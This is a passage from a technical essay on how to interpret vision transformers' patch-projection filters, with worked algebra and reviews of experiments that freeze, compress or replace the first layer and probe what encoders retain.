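The principal components of the filters are the pixel patterns of ME, the filters with their average subtracted. Any allowed rotation leaves them unchanged too, because MRE = RME. Subtracting the average also removes anything that all the filters share, including the face. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had good reason to publish principal components, because these, unlike single filters, are a property of the model's function.

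The pictures are still imperfect evidence of what the model detects. When two singular values are equal, their pictures are not uniquely determined, as with the drifting and flickering waves in the section on image statistics. The filters v and h have the same length and are at right angles, so a program might return the two edges, the two mixtures in the example, or any pair in between. Only the plane that contains v and h is fixed. In practice, nearly equal singular values cause a similar problem, because a small change in the weights can produce very different mixtures.

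Principal components must also be at right angles to one another, even if the model's features aren't. Dey and colleagues suggest that this is why principal components missed the angle of their artificial Gabor filters. The ratios between singular values are more informative than their overall size, which is arbitrary. Doubling everything that writes to the tokens doubles every singular value, but layer normalisation then cancels the change almost exactly.

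### Adam and the choice of axes

The rotation argument shows that many sets of filters would work equally well, but training might still favour some of them. Plain gradient descent doesn't distinguish between rotated copies of the same weights, because rotating the starting point simply rotates the whole course of training. But most transformers, including all of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' models, are trained with Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

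Suppose the gradients for two weights are 1 and 0.1. Gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both equally far. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, let Adam take its first step along the new axes, and rotate back, the first weight moves and the second doesn't.

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) measured how much training with Adam depends on the coordinates used for the weights. They trained a small vision transformer with 16 by 16 patches on ImageNet, rotating the gradients before Adam processed them and rotating the updates back. A random rotation of all the weights together caused a 96% slowdown in training, compared with 16% for the language model GPT-2. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading to one output, which in a patch projection would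 mix the pixels within one filter, did not slow training significantly. Rotations that mixed weights leading to different outputs, and so would mix filters, did slow it.

This is the best reply to the rotation argument, because Adam evidently benefits from the axes that R would mix. However, Maes and colleagues rotated every layer of the vision transformer, so the slowdown may have little to do with the patch projection. They also measured training speed, not whether the filters on the favoured axes are easier to interpret.

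A related experiment suggests that a favoured axis can be meaningless. In GPT-2, a few entries in each token's vector are far larger than the rest, whatever the text. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of the model with different optimisers. The kurtosis of the entries, which is 3 for a bell curve, was 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent. The outliers persisted when one shared gain replaced the separate gains in the normalisation layers, but disappeared when Adam was applied in rotated axes. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outliers are a by-product of the optimiser and don't represent any feature of the input.

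In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but whose attention-head weights were rotated relative to each other. With gradient descent, the two models in each pair stayed equivalent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. Reordering the axes makes no difference to Adam, so a filter's number carries no meaning. Filter 714, which Nguyen and colleagues linked to elephants, needn't resemble filter 714 in a second training run. Muon, a newer optimiser, behaves like gradient descent under these rotations, so the argument that training favours particular axes is weaker for models trained with it.

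None of these experiments examined filter pictures. A direct test would be to train the same vision transformer twice, once with Adam in the usual axes and once with Adam in rotated axes, and measure how closely each filter fits a Gabor pattern. If the filters trained in the usual axes fit much better, individual filters would be more reliable evidence of the features the model detects than the rotation argument alone suggests.

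### The filter and the pattern

Even if the axes were fixed, a filter could look quite different from the thing it detects. Take two pixels with values

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s could be a small light that reaches only the first pixel, and d a change in the overall lighting that reaches both. The filter (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so it detects the light perfectly. Its picture, bright on one side and dark on the other, looks like an edge detector, but the filter subtracts the second pixel, which contains no trace of s, only to cancel d.

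Stefan Haufe and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, and Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues extended it to neural networks in 2017. To find the pattern that accompanies a filter's response, we need the covariance matrix C of the pixels:

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

Each entry of a is the average change in one pixel when the response rises by 1, estimated with a straight line. The denominator is the response variance from the section on image statistics. If s has a variance of 1 and d an independent variance of 4, then

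```
C = 5  4      w =  1      Cw = 1      wᵀCw = 1      a = 1
    4  4          −1           0                        0
```

and the formula recovers the pattern (1, 0), which is where the light appears.

A filter and its pattern would look the same if neighbouring pixels were uncorrelated and equally variable, but in photographs they can differ a great deal. In the four-pixel ring from the section on image statistics, the small edge detector (1, −1, 0, 0) has the pattern (0.5, −0.5, −0.3, 0.3). The filter covers two pixels, but when it responds, the light usually falls off across the whole ring. A filter picture can therefore look finer and more local than the structure that typically triggers the filter.

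For a whole set of filters, the formula becomes

A = CEᵀ(ECEᵀ)⁻¹

and column k of A is the pattern for filter k with the other responses held constant. The two formulas agree if the responses are uncorrelated. In ViT-L/32, which has fewer filters than pixel values, A depends on the photographs. In a model with 768 linearly independent filters and 768 pixel values, A is simply E⁻¹ and the covariance cancels out. So the pattern that belongs to a filter depends on whether we consider that filter alone or together with the others, and a figure of patterns should make clear which was used.

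Filter pictures describe the computation exactly, which is the usual argument for them. Given E and b, we can predict the response to any patch without knowing anything about photographs, and patterns don't replace filters for this purpose. Among inputs of the same length, the one with the largest response also looks like the filter. In the example, this input is proportional to (1, −1), which requires s = 2 and d = −1. It combines a light with a drop in the overall lighting, so it isn't a picture of the light.

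Patterns rest on stronger assumptions than filters do. The formula recovers a cause only if the causes add linearly and the cause of interest is uncorrelated with the others. Objects in photographs hide one another, so their contributions don't add linearly. For real images, it is safer to read the pattern a as an average of what accompanies the response than as a picture of its cause.

### Combined filters

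The first layer's responses affect the model only through the weights that read them. Let u be one row of such a matrix, for example the weights that compute one entry of an attention head's query, the vector that a token uses to look for matching tokens. Leaving aside normalisation and constants, that entry is

u(Ex) = (uE)x

The product uE is a sum of all the filters, weighted by the entries of u. It has one weight per pixel value, so it can be drawn like a filter. If the model contains only the two corner-to-corner mixtures above, u = (1/√2, −1/√2) recovers the vertical-edge filter. A model can therefore contain a vertical-edge detector even though no single filter looks like one.

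The combined filter uE also stays the same when the embedding space is rotated. When E becomes RE, the reading weights u become uRᵀ, and uRᵀRE = uE. Normalisation changes the filter only slightly. With the gain γ and the mean subtraction M folded in, the filter to draw is u diag(γ)ME, and each token's response is divided by that token's standard deviation σ.

Combined filters in attention still leave some freedom, because attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices. As Singh's twins illustrate, rotating both inside a head changes every query and key but none of the scores. For two patches x and y, the score is proportional to

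xᵀEᵀW_QᵀW_K E y

leaving aside constants and position. A singular value decomposition of the matrix between xᵀ and y gives pairs of pixel patterns, one for each patch, that raise the score when they occur together. These pairs don't change under the rotation, although ties between singular values are again a problem.

The neurons of the first MLP are more definite, because each has its own activation function. But attention comes before the MLP and mixes in other patches. With one attention head, and leaving aside normalisation and constants, the input to a neuron at patch i is

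uE x_i + Σ_m a_im uW_O W_V E x_m

where a_im is the attention that patch i pays to patch m, and W_V and W_O carry information from one to the other. A full description of the neuron thus takes one picture for its own patch and another for what arrives through attention. With twelve heads it takes thirteen pictures.

The same algebra shows how a clear filter can have little effect on later computation. If the entry of u for a filter is zero in every matrix applied to the tokens, the filter's response affects only σ, and through it the scale of the other responses. A gain close to zero has a similar effect within one block. Some heads may also depend mostly on the position vectors. *AttentionViz* (2023), which introduces a tool for exploring attention, describes four heads in the first two layers of a vision transformer that match patches to their neighbours on the left, on the right, above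 and below. It also describes two heads that resemble colour and colourless vision, which would be expected if heads use different combinations of the same filters. Random filters can also be combined in this way, which makes the experiments in the next section that freeze them informative.

### Published pictures of combined filters

Pictures of uE for a standard vision transformer are hard to find, although each takes only one matrix multiplication to compute. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) suggests that the weights a vision transformer's layers use to read the tokens may be interpretable as patterns in the image.

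The closest published example comes from a much simpler network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained small classifiers on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. Each has a linear embedding, a layer that multiplies pairs of weighted sums together, and a linear output. With no activation function in the way, the score for a class can be written as

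λ_1(v_1·z)² + λ_2(v_2·z)² + …

where z is the embedded image, each v is a direction that the network reads, and λ is its strength. Pearce and colleagues drew each v in pixel space by multiplying it by the embedding weights, just as uE does. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive directions detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions. For clothing, the strongest directions act as local edge detectors, for instance at the gap between trouser legs.

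Only a small fraction of the strengths were far from zero, and keeping a handful of directions per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest direction was also similar between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. A picture of a combined filter can therefore be both reproducible and important to the output. But the network has no attention and its images are tiny. The pictures also depended on training, because the strongest directions focused on a few outlying pixels when no noise was added to the inputs.

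In deeper layers, combining weights becomes less reliable. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, multiplied the weights of neighbouring layers in InceptionV1, ignoring the activation functions between them. In one case the product revealed a simple structure in a unit that responds to the absence of colour at its centre. The product was misleading for boundary detectors that respond both when fine texture gives way to coarse and when coarse gives way to fine. The weights for the two cases are opposite, so they cancel in the product, and the detector appears to ignore fine texture.

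That kind of cancellation can affect attempts to trace a later feature back to the pixels, but not uE, which involves no activation function. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors, found in three kinds of vision transformer, that combine lines at different angles. A single filter-like picture of such a detector could easily average the lines into a blur.

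### What a filter figure should report

| Item | What to include | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The range of weights in each picture, the shade for zero, and whether the average filter has been subtracted | Whether a vivid picture has large weights, and whether a pattern is merely common to all filters |
| Selection | The total number of filters or components, the number shown, and the rule for choosing them | Whether the pictures are typical |
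| Singular values | The full list, for the filters with their average subtracted | How many patterns carry most of the weight, and which are too closely tied to interpret separately |
| Data covariance | C for a sample of training patches, after the model's own preprocessing | How strongly each filter responds to real images, and what pattern accompanies its response |

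## Experiments that freeze, compress or replace the first layer

A vision transformer's patch projection can pass on information about each patch, and it can also compute features that later layers would otherwise have to compute. An edge-shaped filter may be a detector that the model depends on, or just one of many equally good ways to copy a patch into a token. Looking at the filter doesn't show which it is, so researchers have to change the layer and measure the effect. Most of the experiments in this section had another purpose, such as steadier training or better generated images, so they often change several things at once.

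### Freezing the projection at random values

Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, froze the patch projection at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the model. They used MoCo v3, a training method that needs no labels. It makes two differently cropped and distorted versions of each photograph and trains the model to give matching outputs for the two and different outputs for other photographs.

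The training problem was easy to miss because accuracy dipped suddenly and then recovered, and the finished model still performed respectably, though its accuracy was a percentage point or more lower than it should have been. Chen and colleagues monitored the gradients, the error signals that adjust the weights, and found that a sudden spike caused each dip. The spikes appeared first in the patch projection and reached the last layers tens of training steps later, which suggested freezing the patch projection.

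The researchers trained ViT-B/16 for 100 passes over ImageNet and measured its accuracy with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's frozen outputs.

| Base learning rate | Learned projection | Frozen random projection | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 70.4% | 70.8% | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 72.2% | 72.8% | 0.6 |
| 0.00015 | 71.7% | 73.4% | 1.7 |

The gain of 1.7 points comes from the learning rate at which the learned version was least stable. When each version uses its best rate, the gain is 1.2 points. At the lowest rate, where training was most stable, the gain is 0.4 points, not much more than the 0.1 to 0.3 points that typically separate two runs with identical settings. So the random filters are probably about as good as the learned ones, not better. Freezing them lets the other layers train at a higher learning rate without becoming unstable.

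Freezing also helped three other methods that train without labels. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points with SimCLR and 1.3 with BYOL. With SwAV, where instability made training fail, freezing allowed a higher learning rate and raised accuracy from 65.8% to 66.4%. Chen and colleagues don't consider freezing a complete solution, because a frozen model still becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high. They suspect the instability affects every layer and is easiest to isolate in the first.

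The longer runs kept the random projection, and ViT-B reached 76.5% in them. Pictures of that model's 768 filters would all look like random noise.

### Why random filters are enough

Chen and colleagues explain that a random projection in ViT-B should preserve the information in each patch. Any 768 linearly independent filters do so, and random filters are linearly independent with probability 1 if their weights come from a continuous distribution.

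A random matrix also treats almost all patterns alike. Let G be a 768 by 768 matrix whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1/768. For any patch x, the squared length of Gx equals the squared length of x on average, with a typical error of

√(2/768) ≈ 5%

The same holds for the difference between two patches, so patches that look similar get similar tokens.

Later layers can then build the linear filters they use by adding and subtracting the random ones, as in the combined filter uE from the previous section. A model with a frozen projection may therefore contain many edge detectors, all in the weights applied to the tokens. The experiment shows only that the first layer doesn't have to compute edges, and the model may still use them.

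The explanation doesn't cover every model that Chen and colleagues trained. ViT-Small's tokens have only 384 entries, so its random projection discards half the dimensions of each patch, yet the model reached 72.5%. It probably helps that most of the variance in photographs lies in a small number of smooth patterns, which 384 random filters are more than enough to recover. ViT-Small has no learned version for comparison, though, so we don't know how much discarding those dimensions reduced its accuracy.

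### Stabilising the learned projection instead

If freezing helps only because it steadies training, a learned projection should do just as well once something else steadies it. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, provide a test. Their method, σReparam, replaces every weight matrix W in the model by

γW / σ(W)

where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W and γ is a single learned number. The size of the matrix can then change only through γ, which keeps it from growing too quickly.

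They trained SimCLR models for 300 passes over ImageNet. These are the best linear-probe results for each version:

| Version | Patch projection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Learned | 72.4% |
| Frozen projection | Random | 74.4% |
| σReparam without layer normalisation before each block | Learned | 73.7% |
| σReparam with layer normalisation before each block | Learned | 74.5% |

The best learned projection beats the random one by 0.1 points, effectively a tie. Because σReparam changes every layer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, but it supports the view that freezing helped by making training steadier.

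The frozen version was less reliable, however. When Zhai and colleagues repeated each version ten times, some of the frozen runs ended badly. Freezing protects against large gradients in the early layers but not against a failure they call entropy collapse, in which attention narrows to very few tokens. If a patch spreads its attention over the others in proportions a_1, a_2 and so on, the entropy is

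−Σ a_j log a_j

Attention entropy is about 5.3 nats when attention is spread equally over 196 patches and 0 when it all goes to one patch. A frozen projection can't prevent this entropy from collapsing, because the collapse happens in the attention layers.

*Self-supervised Vision Transformers for 3D Pose Estimation of Novel Objects* (Thalhammer, Weibel and colleagues, 2023) cites the MoCo v3 result as the reason for freezing the patch projection while adapting a pretrained model to recognise objects' orientation. Freezing at this stage tests something different from the MoCo v3 experiment, because pretraining may already have shaped the filters.

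### Treating every pixel as a token

A model can also work without spatial filters. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) made each pixel a separate token. Each filter then has three weights, one per colour, and its picture would be a single coloured square. Such a filter can be colour-opponent, but it can't contain an edge or a stripe. The position vectors start out random, so the model has to learn which pixels are neighbours.

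The team compared this design with 2 by 2 patches on CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixel images in 100 categories) and on shrunken ImageNet photographs.

| Images | Model size | 2 by 2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, shrunken | Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, shrunken | Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, shrunken | Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

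Using single pixels also improved depth estimation, which depends on spatial layout, lowering the average error from 0.80 to 0.72. So a transformer can build all its spatial features after the first layer.

These results don't show that single pixels would beat 16 by 16 filters on ordinary photographs. The comparison models used 2 by 2 filters, which have only 12 weights each, too few to form Gabor patterns. The pixel models also had four times as many tokens as the comparison models. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues kept the number of tokens constant by shrinking the images along with the patches, from 224 pixels across to 14. The single-pixel version performed worst because so little of the image was left. Using single-pixel patches on a full 224 by 224 image would produce 50,176 tokens, 256 times as many as 16 by 16 patches, and attention would make about 65,000 times as many comparisons.

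Patches contribute more than the patterns in their filters, because they also determine which pixels share a token. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this grouping by swapping pixels across the image, in the same way for every image, before cutting it into groups of 256. They concluded that the grouping builds in a stronger assumption about neighbouring pixels than the position vectors do. In the earlier MLP-Mixer experiment, shuffling pixels only within their patches didn't change accuracy. The model evidently benefits from having neighbouring pixels in one token, whatever their order.

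### Replacing the projection with convolutions

The experiments so far reduce what the first layer does. Xiao and colleagues instead expanded it, replacing the patch projection with a stack of four to six 3×3 convolutions and a final linear step. Normalisation and a ReLU follow each 3×3 convolution, so this first stage can apply thresholds, which a patch projection cannot. For example, it can detect an edge anywhere in a small region, which no single linear filter can do.

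To keep the amount of computation the same, they removed one transformer block. ImageNet accuracy still rose by about one to two percentage points in models spanning a 36-fold range of computation. Training also became faster and less sensitive to its settings, and for the first time plain stochastic gradient descent worked about as well as AdamW, the optimizer that vision transformers normally need.

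Computing some features early therefore helps, but the source of the gain is uncertain. Compared with a patch projection, the stack adds nonlinear steps and normalisation, and each token draws on a larger area. With four stride-2 convolutions, that area is 31 by 31 pixels instead of 16 by 16, and with the six-convolution version it is 55 by 55. The areas for neighbouring tokens therefore overlap, so an edge at a patch border is no longer split in two. *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (2021) attributes the benefit of a similar stack to combining ReLU with normalisation, which it credits with steadier training and more varied tokens.

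Adding more convolutions doesn't necessarily help further. Xiao and colleagues note that an earlier hybrid model with 40 convolutional layers before the transformer was no better than the standard design. They conclude that the convolutions mainly affect how easily the model trains. Freezing the projection has a similar effect, although it removes learning from the first stage instead of adding to it.

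The first filters in the convolutional version each cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. That gives each filter 27 weights, too few for a recognisable Gabor pattern, so a model can gain accuracy while pictures of its filters become almost uninformative.

### Forcing the patch through a bottleneck

A random 768 by 768 matrix keeps everything, so the freezing experiments can't show how much of a patch the model needs. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, supply some evidence on this with JiT, a transformer that generates images directly in pixels. JiT is a diffusion model. In training, it receives a mixture of a clean image x and random noise ε,

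z = tx + (1 − t)ε

with t between 0 and 1, and learns to predict x. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and moves towards its own prediction in small steps.

Li and He replaced the patch projection with two linear layers in a row. The first reduces a patch's 768 values to a smaller number, d, and the second expands them to a full token. With no activation function in between, the pair is equivalent to a single projection

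E = BA

where A has d rows and B has d columns. However many filters E has, they are all mixtures of the d filters in A.

The researchers scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. FID passes generated and real images through a trained classifier, summarises its internal responses to each set by their average and covariance, and measures the gap between the summaries. For a single response with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it would be

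(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

JiT-B/16 had an FID of 8.62 with the ordinary projection. Bottlenecks of 32 to 512 values could improve this by up to about 1.3, and a width of 128 gave 7.48. Even with 16 values the model didn't collapse. Li and He kept the bottleneck for their final models, including one for 1024 by 1024 images that reduces each patch from 12,288 values to 128. That model's FID was 4.82, close to the 4.37 of the same-sized model for 256 by 256 images.

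How much information a patch projection must preserve depends on the task. When Li and He trained JiT-B/16 to predict the noise rather than the clean image, FID rose to 372, even without a bottleneck. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which have only 48 values, both prediction targets worked. Clean photographs vary mostly in far fewer than the 768 dimensions of a 16 by 16 patch, but random noise varies independently in all of them, so a model that predicts noise needs enough capacity to represent them all.

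A classifier may tolerate less compression than a generator. JiT starts from noise, so it has to generate fine detail, whereas a classifier may need to get that detail from the image. In the FlexiViT experiment described earlier, removing fine detail lowered a trained classifier's accuracy by about eight points, but the classifier was not retrained.

### Separating space from time

*JVT*, a 2026 video generator modelled on JiT, uses tubes of four frames and 16 by 16 pixels, or 3,072 values. The paper compares a plain tube filter with several narrower designs and adopts one of these, which has two steps. The spatial step applies the same 32 filters to every frame, reducing each frame's patch to 32 numbers, and the temporal step combines the four sets of 32 into a token of 1,152 entries.

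Each spatial filter covers a single frame, so it can't represent movement. The layer as a whole can still be selective for direction because the temporal step mixes the 32 channels and can add flickering patterns together into a moving one, as in the worked example in the section on video. Two striped spatial filters, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle, are enough for both directions, and changing the temporal weights on the same two filters gives other speeds. If the layer processed each channel over time without adding channels together, every filter would be separable in space and time, and the channels could only be combined in the next layer.

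This design therefore requires each frame of every filter to be a mixture of the same 32 pictures, but it does not restrict movement. The 32 pictures are enough for 16 striped patterns in both positions, if none of them is needed for colour.

The scores are Fréchet video distances (FVD), which work like FID but use a network trained on video. Lower is again better.

| Design | Stated width | FVD | Weights in the layer (millions) |
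|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tube filter | none | 145.0 | 3.54 |
| Tube filter with bottleneck | 32 | 147.4 | 0.54 |
| Tube filter with bottleneck | 64 | 135.6 | 1.08 |
| Tube filter with bottleneck | 128 | 142.3 | 2.16 |
| Space, then time | 16 | 143.6 | 0.09 |
| Space, then time | 32 | 135.0 | 0.17 |
| Space, then time | 64 | 143.5 | 0.35 |
| Time, then space | 8 | 151.2 | 2.36 |
| Time, then space | 16 | 149.7 | 4.72 |
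| Time, then space | 32 | 146.6 | 9.44 |

The adopted design beats the plain filter by 10 points with a twentieth of the weights. But a joint filter with a bottleneck does almost as well at width 64, so the gain can't be attributed to separating space from time. The separated design leads the joint one by 12.4 points at width 32, where the weight counts imply that both reduce a tube to 128 numbers, but the joint design leads by 7.9 points at width 64. This reversal suggests that much of the difference is chance, especially since each score is based on only 2,048 generated clips. The safer conclusion is that separating the spatial and temporal steps and discarding most of the tube did no measurable harm.

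Putting the temporal step first gave worse scores than the plain layer at every width. Compression may explain this better than the order itself. A single pixel has only 12 values over four frames, so a temporal step that turns them into 16 or 32 numbers does not compress them. The versions with 16 and 32 numbers can represent the same filters as the plain layer, and their scores are close to the plain layer's 145.0.

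### Why the choice of directions still matters

Freezing shows that a wide first layer doesn't need any particular filters, but some directions in pixel space are still more important than others. If a model can work with 16 or 32 combinations of a patch's 768 values, it must matter which combinations it gets.

Suppose a patch of a diffusion model's noisy input contains a pattern v of length 1 and strength s, plus independent noise of variance n in every value. A filter equal to v has a signal-to-noise ratio of s²/n. Sixteen random filters of length 1, at right angles to one another, capture only 16/768 of the pattern's power on average, while each carries noise of variance n, so even their best combination has a signal-to-noise ratio 48 times lower than v's. A full set of 768 such filters loses nothing. Random weights are therefore adequate in a wide layer and probably poor in a narrow one.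 One could test this by freezing JiT's layer A at random values and repeating the experiment at each width.

Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, give a reason to expect the important directions to be the ones in which images vary most. They keep JiT's bottleneck, with 128 or 256 values, in a generator that replaces attention with layers that multiply weighted sums together. For the best possible prediction of the clean image, they show that the sensitivity to a small change of the input in direction u is

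t/(1 − t)² · uᵀSu

where S is the covariance of the clean images that are still plausible given the noisy input. A direction in which the plausible images hardly differ can be discarded at little cost. The expression uᵀSu has the same form as the response variance wᵀCw, which principal components of image patches maximise.

Applying this formula to the ring of four pixels from the section on image statistics shows how much the noise matters. If the pixels follow a bell curve, a wave with variance λ has a sensitivity of

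tλ / ((1 − t)² + t²λ)

| Wave on the ring | Variance | Sensitivity at t = 0.5 | Sensitivity at t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.82 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Coarse stripes | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| Fine stripes | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

Halfway through generation, the uniform pattern matters about 40 times as much as the fine stripes. Near the end, when little noise remains, they matter almost equally. Roheda and colleagues find that the harm from compression vanishes at that stage, but they assume that clean patches lie exactly on a smooth surface of low dimension. The ring has some variance in every direction, as real photographs do, so the assumption fails once the noise is weaker than that variance. The case for a few dominant directions is therefore stronger for noisy inputs than for the clean photographs a classifier receives.

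This is the best argument for principal-component pictures. If a few directions carry most of what a model needs, a figure that shows those directions is informative even when the individual filters are not. The individual filters in a bottleneck are even more arbitrary than under the rotations in the previous section, because we can replace A by MA and B by BM⁻¹, for any invertible d by d matrix M, without changing E. The set of patterns that can pass through stays the same, and the principal components of E describe it.

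Such a figure would still need checking against the model's behaviour. Li and He trained without weight decay, so traces of the random starting weights may survive in the filters, and the model may not rely on a direction that has large weights. One could remove the directions from a trained model one at a time, rank them by how much FID or accuracy worsens, and compare that ranking with the order of the components.

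## What image models keep and use after the first layer

A wide patch projection passes on nearly everything in a patch, even when its weights are random. Pictures of its filters can therefore show what enters a model, but later blocks may discard much of it. Researchers trace what happens to this information by decoding the tokens at different depths, or by changing the image and checking whether the model's output changes.

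### Fine detail in the Qwen3.8 encoder

*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces fine detail through the image encoder of Qwen3.8, an Alibaba model that answers questions about images. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, projects each patch into a token and passes the tokens through a stack of transformer blocks. A small network called the merger then combines each two-by-two square of tokens into one final token of 2,048 entries, which covers 32 by 32 pixels.

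They first looked at the singular values of the patch projection, the strengths σ_1, σ_2 and so on of its pixel patterns. Effective rank measures how evenly the strength is spread over the patterns. In its usual form, we divide each σ_i by their sum to get a share p_i, and compute

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Effective rank measures how many patterns a layer spreads its strength across. Four patterns of equal strength have an effective rank of 4, but if their strengths are 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is about 1.8. The patch projection of Qwen3.8 has an effective rank of 241.8 out of a possible 768. A matrix of the same shape with independent random weights would have an effective rank above 500, so the trained layer concentrates its strength in fewer patterns.

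A layer with a low effective rank can still retain detail, because a decoder can recover a weak response by multiplying it by a large number. Zhan and colleagues tested recovery directly by training linear decoders to rebuild 32-by-32-pixel regions from the encoder's internal vectors, using 2,560 regions for training and 512 for testing. For each spatial frequency, they computed R², the share of the variation the decoder accounts for, and set the cutoff at the frequency where R² first falls to 0.5.

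| Stage | Cutoff (cycles per final token) | Width of one cycle (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| After the patch projection | 16 | 2 |
| Merger without the transformer blocks | 8.63 | 3.7 |
| Full encoder | 0.77 | 41.6 |

The sampling limit is 16 cycles in 32 pixels, where light and dark pixels alternate. After the full encoder, the finest recoverable cycle is wider than the token's own region. By a rough count, two or three independent numbers per colour are enough to describe patterns that coarse, so most of the token's 2,048 entries must hold something other than a linear copy of its pixels. The transformer blocks seem to cause most of the loss. The middle row is only a rough guide to the merger's share of the loss, because without the blocks the merger receives tokens unlike those it was trained on.

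In a second test, Zhan and colleagues showed the encoder stripes with two cycles per token, then the same stripes with light and dark swapped. They measured the cosine distance between the resulting vectors (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them). The distance was 1.4231 (about 115 degrees) after the patch projection and 0.0687 (about 21 degrees) in the final tokens.

A linear layer should produce a large distance here, because swapping light and dark reverses the sign of the filters' responses to the stripes, as when it turned 8 into −8 in the first worked example. Only the part of the vector that stays the same, such as the constant b, keeps the distance below 2. The final distance is small even for this encoder. In another test, unrelated pieces of images had an average similarity of 0.264, or a distance of about 0.74.

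A picture of the first-layer filters can show fine stripes that a linear decoder can barely recover from the final representation. This result comes from one encoder. A nonlinear decoder might recover more, as might a linear decoder trained on more data, since 2,560 examples are few for a decoder that reads 2,048 entries.

### Detail that is present but unused

Some information about small shapes survives in the final tokens. Zhan and colleagues placed between 6 and 20 shapes, each 10 to 12 pixels wide, in a strip ten tokens long. A linear classifier predicted the number of shapes from the final tokens without error. It may have relied on the total area covered, which grows with the number of shapes, rather than on the individual shapes.

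The language model that receives these tokens did much worse. It counted correctly at least 93.3% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 26.7% of the time when the numbers were equal, and never when there were more shapes than tokens. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available but doesn't show that the model uses it.

Enlarging an image spreads each pattern over more tokens, which lowers its frequency per token. In one photograph, a logo with four white stripes covered two tokens, and the model counted three stripes. It counted all four after a fourfold enlargement spread the logo over eight tokens. When Zhan and colleagues chose the enlargement to suit the fine detail in each image, the average score of one version of Qwen3.8 on 29 benchmarks rose from 72.84% to 75.50%. Its score on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, rose from 47.16% to 70.88%.

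These gains suggest that the model had been missing detail in the pixels. But the average prompt also grew from 1,389 to 3,352 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

### The amount of detail and its position

Kitessa and Zhao's *Beyond Compression* (2026) seems at first to show the opposite, because fine detail became easier to read after the first layer. They studied DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model that learns to match images with captions. They converted 10,000 ImageNet photographs to greyscale, divided the spatial frequencies into 12 bands, and computed each band's share of the image's power, a sum of squared wave strengths. They then trained linear probes to predict these shares from the models' internal vectors, and scored the probes by the correlation between predicted and true shares, averaged over the bands.

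| Model | After the patch projection | Middle layer | Last block | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Kitessa and Zhao take the low scores in the first column as a sign that the patch projection blurs the image. The measurement can't show that. At this stage they averaged the tokens over all N patches, and since the layer is linear,

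(1/N) Σ (Ex_i + b) = Ex̄ + b

where x̄ is the average patch. Averaging the patches removes most of the detail before the probe receives anything. Power also involves squares, so stripes and their reverse have equal power but opposite responses, and a linear probe on a linear layer can't register that they are equally strong. In Qwen3.8, where the decoders worked on individual regions, detail survived the patch projection right up to the sampling limit.

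The later columns needn't conflict with the Qwen3.8 results either. Power measures how much fine detail an image contains, whereas the Qwen3.8 tests depend on exactly where that detail is. The sum of squares used for motion energy doesn't depend on where the stripes start, and the same method works for stationary stripes. If the transformer blocks compute sums like this and drop the original responses, a probe could read how much fine texture there is, but stripes and their reverse would produce nearly identical tokens.

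That explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different encoders. Running both kinds of test on one encoder would check it. Another result from Zhan and colleagues is consistent with the explanation. As they slid a small pattern from one token's region into the next, single-token similarity fell from 1.00 to −0.06 when measured after the patch projection, but only to 0.68 when measured in the final tokens, so the final tokens depend less on the pattern's exact position.

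A region's final token also depends on what surrounds the region. When Zhan and colleagues cropped an image to an eighth of its width and height around one region, the region's pixels and its vector after the patch projection stayed the same, but its final token's similarity to the original dropped to 0.389. Final tokens evidently store context in some of the space that pixel detail no longer takes up.

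### Differences between neighbouring tokens

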